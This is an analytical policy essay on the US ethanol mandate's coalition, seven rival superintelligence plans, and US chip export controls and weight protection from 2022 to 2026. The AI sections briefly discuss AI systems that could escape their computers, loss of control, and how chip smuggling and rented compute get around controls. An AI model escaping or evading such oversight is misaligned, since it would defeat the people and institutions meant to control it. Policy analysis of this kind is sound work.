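In the summer of 2012 the worst drought in decades pushed corn above $8 a bushel. Governors of several states with large poultry and livestock industries asked for a waiver, and the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization called for a suspension of the mandate. EPA refused again that November. Its modelling suggested that a waiver would lower corn prices by about 1% on average and would have no effect in most scenarios. Refiners had stockpiled RINs and relied on ethanol to raise the octane of their petrol, so they would have kept buying it. EPA's legal test made a waiver harder to win as the industry reorganised itself around ethanol.

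Producers made very little cellulosic fuel, the kind environmental groups had wanted most. The 2007 law required 100 million gallons of it in 2010. EPA cut that to 6.5 million, and producers fell short of even that. Refiners had to buy waiver credits in place of fuel that was not for sale, until a federal appeals court threw out the 2012 target in January 2013. For 2022 the law required 16 billion gallons, but EPA required less than 1 billion. Most of what now qualifies as cellulosic is gas from landfills and similar sources, which limits demand to the small number of vehicles that can run on it, according to EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026).

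Corn ethanol was also nearing a limit, because most American petrol contains 10% ethanol and annual sales of about 135 billion gallons leave room for 13.5 billion gallons of it. As the mandate approached this "blend wall" in 2013, RIN prices rose from a few cents to about $1.40. EPA responded by setting volumes below the statutory schedule, which pleased refiners but led growers to sue. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit held that EPA could waive volumes for a shortage of renewable fuel but not for weak demand.

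### Whether corn ethanol is cleaner than petrol

Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, re-examined the mandate's effect on land use with data from 2008 to 2016, the first eight years after its expansion. They compared actual outcomes with an estimate of what would have happened if ethanol had only met the volume required by the 2005 law. One statistical model separated the mandate's effect on crop prices from the effects of weather, grain stocks and outside demand. Others, based on 3.6 million fields and a national land survey, estimated how farmers adjust their planting when prices change. The team then located the converted land with satellite data and estimated how much carbon its soil and plants had lost.

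They attributed 5.5 billion gallons of ethanol a year to the expansion. The expansion raised corn prices by about 31%, soybean prices by 19% and wheat prices by 20%. Farmers planted 2.8 million more hectares of corn each year, mostly by growing it more often on the same fields. Total cropland was 2.1 million hectares larger than it would otherwise have been, partly because farmers retired less land to grass. Farmers also used more fertiliser, and 5.3% more nitrate leached from their fields.

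The larger cropland area released or failed to absorb about 398 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Spread over 30 years of extra ethanol production, that is 29.7 grams per megajoule, and fertiliser emissions raise it to 38.7. EPA had estimated in 2010 that land-use change inside the United States would reduce emissions by 3.8 grams per megajoule. When Lark and colleagues replaced that figure with their own, EPA's estimate for ethanol rose from 73.2 to 115.7 grams, 24% above petrol.

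The 24% figure depends on starting from EPA's estimate. The same substitution in California's official figures leaves ethanol 12.5% worse than petrol. In GREET, Argonne National Laboratory's life-cycle model, it takes ethanol from 42% cleaner than petrol to 3% cleaner. Lark and colleagues described these revisions as partial and asked for a full reanalysis.

Argonne's researchers have long found that ethanol has lower greenhouse gas emissions than petrol, and a 2019 study led by an economist at the Department of Agriculture put the saving at 39% to 43%. Both took account of higher corn yields and more efficient distilleries, and both assumed little land-use change. In a March 2022 response to Lark's team, Farzad Taheripour of Purdue University and co-authors from Argonne and elsewhere argued that the team had overstated the carbon lost from converted land, much of which farmers had cropped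 before, and had counted some fertiliser emissions twice. But even with all the added fertiliser emissions removed, corn ethanol comes to 106.7 grams on EPA's figures, about 15% above petrol.

Another group of critics pointed out that corn prices also follow oil prices. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Falconi et al* that their price model already compares actual prices with a scenario in which everything except the mandate stays the same. They added that their price and land estimates fall within the range of earlier studies, so most of the disagreement is about how much carbon each converted hectare loses. Some rival estimates come from one industry-supported model that is sensitive to how its users classify land. In *Choices in land representation materially affect modeled biofuel carbon intensity estimates*, Plevin, Jones and colleagues (2022) found the same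 sensitivity in a different model. The choice of which land farmers could convert was among the most influential they tested.

Lark's team has the better evidence on what American farmers did, because it observed prices and fields. But the 95% confidence interval for its corn price effect is 5% to 70%, and the published emissions ranges omit that uncertainty. If the effect on land and fertiliser were half as large, ethanol would be about 4% worse than petrol on EPA's figures and about 24% better on Argonne's. Lark's team measured land conversion only in the United States, so each total still relies on EPA's or Argonne's own model for land cleared abroad, which was Searchinger's original concern. EPA's figure for that land is about 30 grams and Argonne's is about 5, which explains nearly all of the gap between the two totals. On this evidence, a large climate benefit from corn ethanol looks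 unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

### Refiners against growers

Since then, the dispute has mostly been over who must comply. The 2005 law exempted refineries that process no more than 75,000 barrels a day for the first few years, and let them petition for an extension if the mandate caused them disproportionate hardship. Unless EPA requires other refiners to make up the exempted gallons, each exemption lowers demand for renewable fuel.

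EPA granted dozens of these petitions during Donald Trump's first term, which angered corn states that had voted for him. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a refinery could win an exemption even after years without one. The Biden administration rejected nearly all pending petitions, courts overturned many of those refusals, and a backlog built up. In August 2025 EPA cleared most of it with 63 full exemptions, 77 partial ones and 28 denials, according to DTN's *EPA Proposes RFS Reallocation Options* (2025).

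EPA then proposed requiring other refiners to make up either half or all of the volumes exempted for 2023–25. Forty-two members of Congress, including the entire Texas delegation, objected to that plan and to the new volumes (Farm Policy News, *EPA biofuel reallocation proposal reportedly could trim demand*, 2025). EPA settled on 70%. The American Petroleum Institute complained that this rewarded exempted refineries at the expense of everyone else. AFPM, the refiners' trade association, challenged the rule in court on 29 May 2026 (AFPM, 2026).

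Three months later EPA exempted 29 small refineries from 1.76 billion RINs for 2025, the largest such exemption in the programme's history. In October, shortly before the congressional elections, the agency proposed to reallocate the full volume, either split between 2026 and 2027 or all in 2027, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (2026). The ethanol industry's main association asks EPA to restore 770 million RINs, the part of the exemption that the agency had not already allowed for, according to NAFB's *Renewable Fuels Group Backs EPA Plan to Restore RFS Volumes*. Comments closed on 4 December.

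Growers also want to get past the blend wall by selling E15, petrol with up to 15% ethanol, all year. Smog rules restrict its sale in summer across much of the country. According to 10News' *House votes to end summer restrictions on cheaper gas blend*, the House voted 218–203 in May 2026 to lift the restriction, and the vote split more by region than by party. *US Senate faces tough vote on nationwide E15 gasoline sales expansion* (Renshaw and Cavale, 2026) lists fiscal conservatives, refinery-state lawmakers and some environmental groups among the opponents. AgWired's *Farm Bill with E15 Reported Out of Senate Ag Committee* (2026) reports that a Senate committee voted 12–11 in September to approve a farm bill that included E15.

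### The volumes for 2026 and 2027

The statutory schedule ended in 2022. Since then, EPA has set the volumes in consultation with the departments of energy and agriculture. The law lists factors EPA must consider, including climate change, water quality, energy security, fuel costs, jobs and food prices, but does not weight them.

The rule of March 2026 requires 25.82 billion RINs (compliance credits) in 2026 and 25.98 billion in 2027, or 26.81 and 27.02 billion with the reallocated volumes. These are the highest levels in the programme's history and more than 15% above those of 2023–25. The 2026 figure is also 1.8 billion above the June 2025 proposal, mostly because of a change in how credits are counted. EPA had planned to give imported fuels and feedstocks half the usual credit, then postponed the change to 2028 or soon after. Because imports will still earn full credit in 2026, the target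 had to rise to require the same amount of fuel. EPA expects 21.87 billion physical gallons in 2026, slightly fewer than the 22.10 billion expected under the proposal.

The mandate still reserves 15 billion gallons for corn ethanol, although EPA expects ethanol use to fall short of that and other fuels to fill the gap. The growth is in diesel substitutes, made largely from soybean oil. Production and use of these fuels would have to rise by more than 60% from 2025 levels. Soybean growers now have as much reason to defend the mandate as corn growers do.

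In its press release, EPA (2026) gave farm income and energy independence as the rule's purposes and did not mention climate change. The same rule removed renewable electricity from the programme, although environmental advocates had hoped that electricity used to charge electric cars could earn credits. Credits for electricity "were never about helping farmers", according to EPA's *Detailed Fact Sheet* (2026). The agency expects the rule to cut dependence on foreign oil by about 300,000 barrels a day, roughly 1.5% of American consumption. The share is small, but the war with Iran had raised petrol prices, and supporters of E15 were citing the war in their arguments that spring, according to KBIA's *House passage of E15 bill praised in corn states* (2026).

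### Why the mandate outlived its coalition

Farm interests and advocates of energy security, the two groups still in the coalition, have compatible goals. Each gallon of American ethanol raises demand for corn and replaces some oil, whatever its effect on the climate. In Yandle's theory, a commercial interest needs a public moral case, and energy independence could serve as one after the environmental case weakened.

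The mandate also has no end date, so its opponents need a new law to remove it, and they want different things. Refiners want to buy fewer credits, livestock producers want cheap feed, and environmental groups want cleaner fuels or electric cars, which could mean a stricter mandate instead of none. The opponents agreed on ending the tax credit in 2011, which was a simple cut in spending, but they have never agreed on what should replace the mandate. Repeal might also change less than they hope. Lark and colleagues suggest that lowering the required volumes may now have a weaker effect, because the distilleries are already built and ethanol has an established market.

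Control passed to EPA, and through it to whoever is president. Growers and fuel producers have won most disputes over total volume, and small refineries have won many over exemptions. Larger refiners pay part of the cost of both. The statute still lists climate as a factor, but environmental groups cannot make EPA give it much weight.

Their departure counts as a fracture because it came after the law took effect and the groups divided according to the purposes they had declared beforehand. Growers, for example, had no reason to leave over a carbon estimate. But the split began with a dispute about facts. The groups could have stayed together despite their different purposes if Argonne's figures had persuaded everyone or cellulosic fuel had arrived on schedule. The fights between growers and refiners are not fractures, because most refiners opposed the mandate from the start.

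## Rival plans for superintelligence ask for the same measures, 2024–2026

The scrubber and ethanol coalitions each formed around a single statute. Supporters of rival plans for superintelligence have no shared statute, so a coalition among them would have to start from measures that several plans propose. Seven prominent plans appeared between June 2024 and July 2026. They overlap strongly on one measure, locating AI chips. The overlap on evaluations, export controls and weight protection is patchy, because some plans reject these measures and others use the same terms for different things.

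### What each plan is for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected superintelligence by about 2030 and wanted the United States and its allies to build it before China, with enough of a lead to slow down and make it safe. He thought an early safety treaty was unrealistic and wanted to offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. His most urgent demand was secrecy, because he thought American laboratories guarded their model weights and research methods so poorly that China could steal them. He expected the American government to eventually take charge of the work.

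*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years while governments create institutions that could handle it. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape the computers they run on. Developers would need licences for large training runs, and operators would need them for large data centres. Developers would also have to show regulators that their models lacked forbidden abilities.

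*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the deterrence camp's plan to stop any state from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. It supports chip tracking and weight protection for another reason, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which it treats as an interest all states share. The CAIS Action Fund then based its advice to the US government on the same strategy. It asked for robust export controls and mandatory location checks on advanced chips, and presented its proposals as a way to protect "U.S. leadership and global stability".

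Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They want societies to become resilient enough to absorb AI's failures as the technology spreads. They argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on publishing weights. They think such limits are hard to enforce because the knowledge spreads and training a model of any given ability gets cheaper. In their view, the limits would also leave everyone dependent on a few companies' models, so a single flaw could do damage everywhere.

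The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published in July, aims for American dominance in AI. It calls for stricter enforcement of export controls, location checks to keep advanced chips out of hostile countries, and government tests of American and Chinese models for national security risks. But it tells the government to encourage open models, whose weights anyone can download, because they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value".

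In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), from the halt camp, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. Members would ban the largest training runs, find existing chips, track new ones and inspect how data centres use them. They would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls and then sanctions, and members could disrupt their projects if those failed.

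The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* followed in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote both it and the earlier *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* was a prediction, whereas *AI 2040* recommends a course of action, called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A is meant to give society time to prepare, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo, report that it is also meant to be reversible. If the deal collapsed, governments would destroy the data centres built under it, because otherwise a new race could begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the old one.

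### Plans A to D

The name "Plan A" comes from a scheme the AI Futures Project had used internally to sort strategies by who is in charge and how much time they gain. Marsh sets out the four types in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the project's blog.

In Plan A, the United States and China slow down together under a verified agreement for about ten years. In Plan B, the American government is in charge but has no strong agreement with China. It tries to build a lead of at least a year to use for alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match what people intend, and sabotages rival projects that refuse to cooperate. In Plan C, companies are in charge, and the leading one cares enough about alignment to use some of its lead on it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses the same letters and puts that lead at two to nine months. In Plan D, companies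 race, the leader isn't worried, and only a handful of its employees work on the danger, so it gains almost no time. The project has since added Plan S, an indefinite halt.

Marsh thinks catastrophe is much less likely under Plan A than under Plan B, and less likely under Plan B than under Plans C or D. A race under Plan B has no good ending. Washington could try to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that it can't be sure of. China might see either coming and escalate towards war. The two governments could still make a deal late in the race, but by then both would have spent years making chips that the other side would struggle to count. Marsh nevertheless considers Plans C and D the most likely and Plan A the least. *AI 2040* puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens, according to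 Rodriguez and Cox.

Only some of the seven plans fit this scheme. MIRI's treaty and the first stage of *A Narrow Path* are close to Plan S. Aschenbrenner's proposal resembles Plan B, since his government would gain a lead and use part of it for safety. The AI Action Plan leaves development to companies, as Plans C and D do, but does not discuss giving up any of the lead. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect threats from rivals to slow everyone down, whoever is in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a sudden leap that anyone would need extra time to prepare for.

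Marsh also uses the scheme to look for policies that would help whichever plan governments follow. Only two specific proposals on chips qualify. One is a registry, which intelligence agencies could begin by detecting large, hot data centres from afar, while the government used its existing legal powers to count chips at home. The other is a kit that would limit a data centre to running finished models (inference), so that it could not train new ones. Marsh lists export controls and highly secure data centres separately, among policies that might do more harm than good.

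### The measures side by side

The table shows each plan's position on four measures, with a short quotation from the plan or the part where the position appears.

| Plan | Evaluations | Chip tracking | Export controls | Weight protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Developers test their own models' alignment ("Superalignment") | No, but training sites should be in America or allied countries ("Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster") | Not a main demand | Yes, and research secrets too ("Lock Down the Labs") |
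| *A Narrow Path* | Yes, as a condition of a licence (Phase 0) | Indirectly, by licensing large data centres (Phase 0) | Not a main demand | Main concern is models that escape, not theft (Phase 0) |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Not one of its three pillars | Yes, "knowing reliably where high-end AI chips are" | Yes, to stop "smuggling to rogue actors" | Yes, against rogue actors (executive summary) |
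| *AI as Normal Technology* | Doubtful; prefers safeguards where people use AI (Part III) | Rejects the restrictions that tracking would enforce (Part IV) | No (Part IV) | Opposes bans on open weights (Part IV) |
| *2025 AI Action Plan* | Yes, for American and Chinese models (Pillar III) | Yes, to keep chips out of hostile countries (Pillar III) | Yes, against adversaries (Pillar III) | Yes, but it also encourages open weights (Pillar I) |
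| Scher and colleagues | Limits training by size instead (section 4) | Yes, "Locate and consolidate existing AI chips" | Yes, against countries outside the treaty (section 4) | Not a main component; restricts research instead (section 4) |
| *AI 2040* | Yes, with outsiders studying the models themselves (transparency supplement) | Yes, with joint American and Chinese inspection (verification supplement) | Undecided: "enforcing or repealing export controls" | Yes, but it publishes the research (transparency supplement) |

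No measure has the support of all seven plans. Four propose chip tracking, and the data-centre licences in *A Narrow Path* would produce much of the same information. Only three clearly propose export controls.

### Why chip tracking comes closest to agreement

Plans with very different ends rely on chips because chips are scarce, expensive and easier to count than ideas. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* roughly estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would go about six times slower (with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times) if developers had a tenth as much computing power for research.

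MIRI's treaty and Plan A would at first use chip records in nearly the same way. Scher and colleagues would ban holdings of more than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes how Plan A would bring chips under monitoring. The two governments would tell the few firms that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. They would trace older chips through sales records and electricity use, then move them to data centres that each side could inspect. The project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the hidden 1.5%.

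The same essay argues that China might accept such a deal because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The equipment would be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre.

The two plans differ in what should happen once the inspectors are in place. MIRI's supporters would use the records to hold AI roughly where it is. Under Plan A, both governments would raise a shared limit on capabilities at the same pace, pause in the mid-2030s at systems as good as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. In the early 2030s, someone would therefore ask the inspectors to approve a training run that Plan A's supporters expect and that MIRI's supporters believe the treaty exists to prevent. If the two groups had campaigned together for the inspections, this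 disagreement would split them.

The disagreement might also be mild. Both groups want to avoid losing control of AI, and Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. The alternatives that the AI Futures Project takes seriously include an indefinite halt and a version of its own plan that would limit computing power more than research methods. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, had objected that Plan A would let the world accumulate "dry tinder", meaning chips that people could quickly turn to dangerous research if the deal broke down. Better or worse results on alignment could bring the two groups back together. They would not reconcile either group with the White House, which wants the same records for a blockade of China.

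### One name for different measures

Under MIRI's treaty, China would help run the system, and export controls would apply to countries that stay out. Under the AI Action Plan, the controls apply mainly to China. A senator could vote for "strong export controls" with either plan in mind, but an official deciding whether to approve a shipment to Shanghai could not follow both.

The AI Futures Project's staff disagree among themselves about these controls. Marsh argues that chip controls complicate bargaining because they make racing more attractive to the United States and less attractive to China. If Washington wants a deal and Beijing is stalling, that pressure could help. If both already lean towards a deal, a stronger American position could persuade Washington that it doesn't need one. Marsh prefers to let China buy chips that carry verification devices, partly because a plain ban encourages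 smuggling. The plans already differ on export controls before anyone has formed a coalition, so this dispute is poor evidence that conflict returns only when officials apply a measure.

The plans differ even more over evaluations. Aschenbrenner wanted developers to find dangerous goals in their own models before those models became too powerful to correct. *A Narrow Path* uses a test to decide whether a developer gets a licence. The AI Action Plan includes tests of Chinese models, partly to find hidden weaknesses or foreign influence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that testing a model on its own can show whether it is safe, since the harm depends on who uses it and how. They would put most defences elsewhere, such as in email systems that filter out fraud. Scher and colleagues rely on the size of a training run because they think nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI. They would not let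 development resume on a good test score alone, and suggest waiting for a years-long record of solved alignment problems, among other conditions.

### Secret weights and public research

Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both a model's weights and the methods that produced it. Plan A would keep the weights inside guarded data centres but require companies to publish nearly all of their research, including code, experiments and records of training runs. Astral Codex Ten says the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices as they left.

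The case for publishing is that outside researchers could spot dangerous work, and companies would have less reason to race for methods that their competitors would see at once. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* expresses this hope in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Plan A accepts that secret projects would benefit too. Its very rough guess is that about 67% of advances in methods would leak, compared with about 14% under the strictest secrecy it considered. It still prefers publication because it considers bad regulation a greater worry than secret projects.

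In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter from the halt camp warned that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which inspecting large data centres could not prevent. The commenter wanted criminal penalties for sharing advanced methods. One of the scenario's authors replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if they gained political support. Another participant asked what would happen if Washington and Beijing both learned of such a method and kept it from everyone else, since each could then use it without the other knowing.

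Deterrence sets a different limit on secrecy. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep weights from terrorists, but they also expect states to spy on each other's projects and sabotage the most threatening ones. A laboratory as secure as Aschenbrenner wanted would be harder for a rival to watch or disable, so very good security could weaken the threat of sabotage that the strategy depends on.

All three could therefore support a law that required AI companies to have "strong security". Whoever wrote the regulations would then have to decide whether training methods count as secrets and whether Chinese inspectors may enter the buildings. Aschenbrenner's supporters would treat the methods as secrets and keep the inspectors out, while Plan A would let the inspectors in and not treat the methods as secrets.

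## Chip controls and the protection of model weights, 2022–2026

Export controls on AI chips have the longest record of any measure in the rival plans, because the United States has applied them against China since October 2022. Groups with different aims supported them, and officials have since had to decide which chips companies may sell, to whom and on what terms. The protection of model weights has a shorter record, because governments have mostly left it to the companies that build the models.

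### The 2022 rules

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the fastest AI processors and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. It said China used advanced computing to build weapons, speed up military decisions and run surveillance. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had stated a broader aim, which was to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

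Keeping chips from an army and keeping a lead over a country are different purposes. The first purpose would allow sales to a Chinese online shop if inspectors could confirm where the chips went, but the second might not. Officials put off choosing between them by restricting chips mainly by performance, with one limit on calculation speed and another on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, then designed the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned chips but exchanged data more slowly. It sold them in China until the Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023. Its next chip for China, the H20, calculated much more slowly than the banned chips.

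### Control, diffusion and leverage

In late 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, sorted the people shaping American AI exports into supporters of control, diffusion and leverage. The analysis was mainly about how much to share with countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but the division also fits the dispute over China.

Supporters of control want to keep advanced chips and models within a small group of close allies. Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this, arguing that a Gulf state hosting American data centres could steal model weights or seize the buildings just as AI became decisive. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar view of China and opposes selling it chips, as does John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China.

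Some people who worry about AI safety also support chip controls, because they fear that each new competitor would leave the others less time for testing. They would rather have two countries racing than five. But denying chips to others slows AI as a whole only if the leader also slows down, and the controls don't require that.

Meta, the investor Marc Andreessen and the policy researcher Dean Ball support diffusion and oppose controls on models. They think American technology should spread before Chinese technology does, and that restrictions would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. Jacob Helberg, whom Trump chose as the State Department's top economic official, wanted to offer the world an alternative to Chinese AI "built for surveillance". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, extends the argument to China. He told a Senate committee that the United States is best served when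 the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

Supporters of leverage would trade access for concessions. Some want foreign governments to adopt safety and security standards, and others want to draw them away from Beijing. The Biden administration approved a deal between Microsoft and G42, the UAE's leading technology company, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Marsh prefers to sell China chips with verification devices, which is the same kind of bargain.

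Which strategy people prefer also depends on how soon they expect AI to advance. If a sudden leap in AI is a few years away, even a brief delay for China could be decisive. If AI spreads over decades, China has time to build its own chip industry, and America may lose more from missed chip sales than it gained from the delay.

### Selling the H200

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy and required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and approved large chip deals with Gulf states. Aschenbrenner's side and Andreessen's had both wanted American dominance, but they disagreed over whether to pursue it by keeping the technology at home or by selling it abroad.

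US policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20. In July it said it would allow them, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, after a meeting with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much faster chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers. The Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority, had disappeared from the annual defence bill after Huang met Trump, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

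In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse such licences and began to consider each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions:

- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, or reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
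- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Buyers had to follow screening procedures.
- The government collected a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the United States.

None of these conditions required a device that reported where a chip was or what it was doing. The rule therefore gave Marsh's side little of what it wanted from a sale and gave supporters of denial even less.

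By 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

The Chinese government then withheld permission for large-scale imports, leaving about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Several big internet companies received only about 10,000 each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes the restriction to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it stopped shipping them without explaining why.

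Huang argues that a ban would protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from competition, while sales would keep China dependent on American products. Amodei answered in January 2026 that China will develop its own chips "one way or another", so selling to it only gives it a boost in the meantime (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). The chips stuck in Hong Kong are evidence for Amodei's view, because China kept limiting its dependence even when Washington offered to sell. However, Beijing may have learned from four years of American restrictions not to rely on American suppliers, in which case Huang was right about the effect of bans, but sales resumed too late to prevent it.

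The H200 decision split people who had supported the controls. In July 2025 the White House called for stricter enforcement, and five months later it traded part of the controls away. To bargain with the controls, the government must be willing to relax them, which supporters of denial want to rule out. The dispute between the White House and the China hawks in Congress counts as a fracture because their purposes conflicted when officials applied the rules. Huang's quarrel with Amodei is different, since Huang never supported the controls and the two disagree mostly about how China will behave.

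Most Republicans accepted the H200 decision at first, and the open revolt came eleven months later. In late October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Huang admitted an affair but said he did not believe she was a spy, and Beijing called the espionage claims unfounded. Democrats won both houses of Congress around the same time. A scandal and an election are the kind of outside shock that Yandle expected to change such alliances, so the revolt is weaker evidence for the thesis than the H200 decision.

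### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Megaspeed was already under investigation for suspected smuggling. On 3 December Huang told senators that computers containing Nvidia chips had reached China illegally through "our customers' customers' customer", but said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China is not allowed to buy. The study does not show that anyone smuggled the chips, because Chinese companies could also rent Blackwells in other countries.

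A new rule restricting such rentals took effect on 19 November. (It calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order now requires.) A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to receive advanced American chips if it rents a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of processing performance. An H100 rates roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of those chips. MIRI's draft treaty would allow only about 16 outside monitored sites. Its limit is lower because the treaty is meant to leave no room for a secret project, while the American rule only has to make large training runs difficult for Chinese companies.

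The new rule has two exemptions that suit a race better than a slowdown. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for an American-owned company that reports on them. The rule also lets Chinese companies keep renting computing power for systems that recommend products and videos. Tencent's president nevertheless said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

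Officials within the administration seem to have disagreed about the rule. The department's announcement said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release, wording that WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign of a split. The law firm also notes that the department used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over rentals. Licences for purchases and rentals are both decided case by case, so the same officials could let Tencent buy thousands of H200s and refuse to let it rent a few thousand in Malaysia.

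Congress is trying to limit that discretion. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate's defence bill contains three measures on chips: the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over advanced chip exports, and a revised version would permanently ban sales of the best chips to China. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling China the machines that make chips.

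That act would let companies verify a chip's location through inspections, written statements or signals from the chip. Signals are the hardest method to evade and, according to a September study cited by Infobae, the cheapest. Nvidia's trade association opposed the act, but Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster that the company could meet its requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software.

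In early December the bills were still pending. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill, while the White House had offered technical advice and some wording but no endorsement. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Supporters of the Chip Security Act have not split, because nobody has yet had to decide who may read the records. The AI Overwatch Act is already opposed by those who want to keep chip sales available as a concession to Beijing, since a permanent ban would leave a president little to offer.

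### When a chip ban hurts a treaty

Marsh thinks that under Plan B, in which Washington tries to build a lead over China, export controls on AI chips would probably help, at least if advanced AI arrives soon. Under Plan A, the agreed slowdown, the same controls could do harm because they encourage smuggling and push China to make its own chips.

An export ban that smugglers partly evade can still slow China in an AI race, but it can also make a treaty harder to verify. Suppose that Chinese companies would openly buy 800,000 American chips without a ban, and that smugglers would bring in 200,000 with one. The ban would cut China's supply by three-quarters. But treaty inspectors would have no sales records for the 200,000 smuggled chips, whereas without the ban they would have had records for all 800,000. If inspectors could trace all but 1.5% of the openly sold chips (the AI Futures Project's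 estimate for Plan A), 12,000 would stay hidden. To leave no more than that hidden under the ban, they would have to find 94% of the smuggled chips without sales records.

Chinese-made chips create a similar problem. Chinese manufacturers would know where they had sent their chips, but the US government would have to trust records it could not independently check. Export controls would also weaken once China could supply itself. If superintelligence is three years away, that may happen too late to matter to someone who wants to win a race. It would matter far more to someone who expects to need controls for twenty years or to negotiate a treaty after ten.

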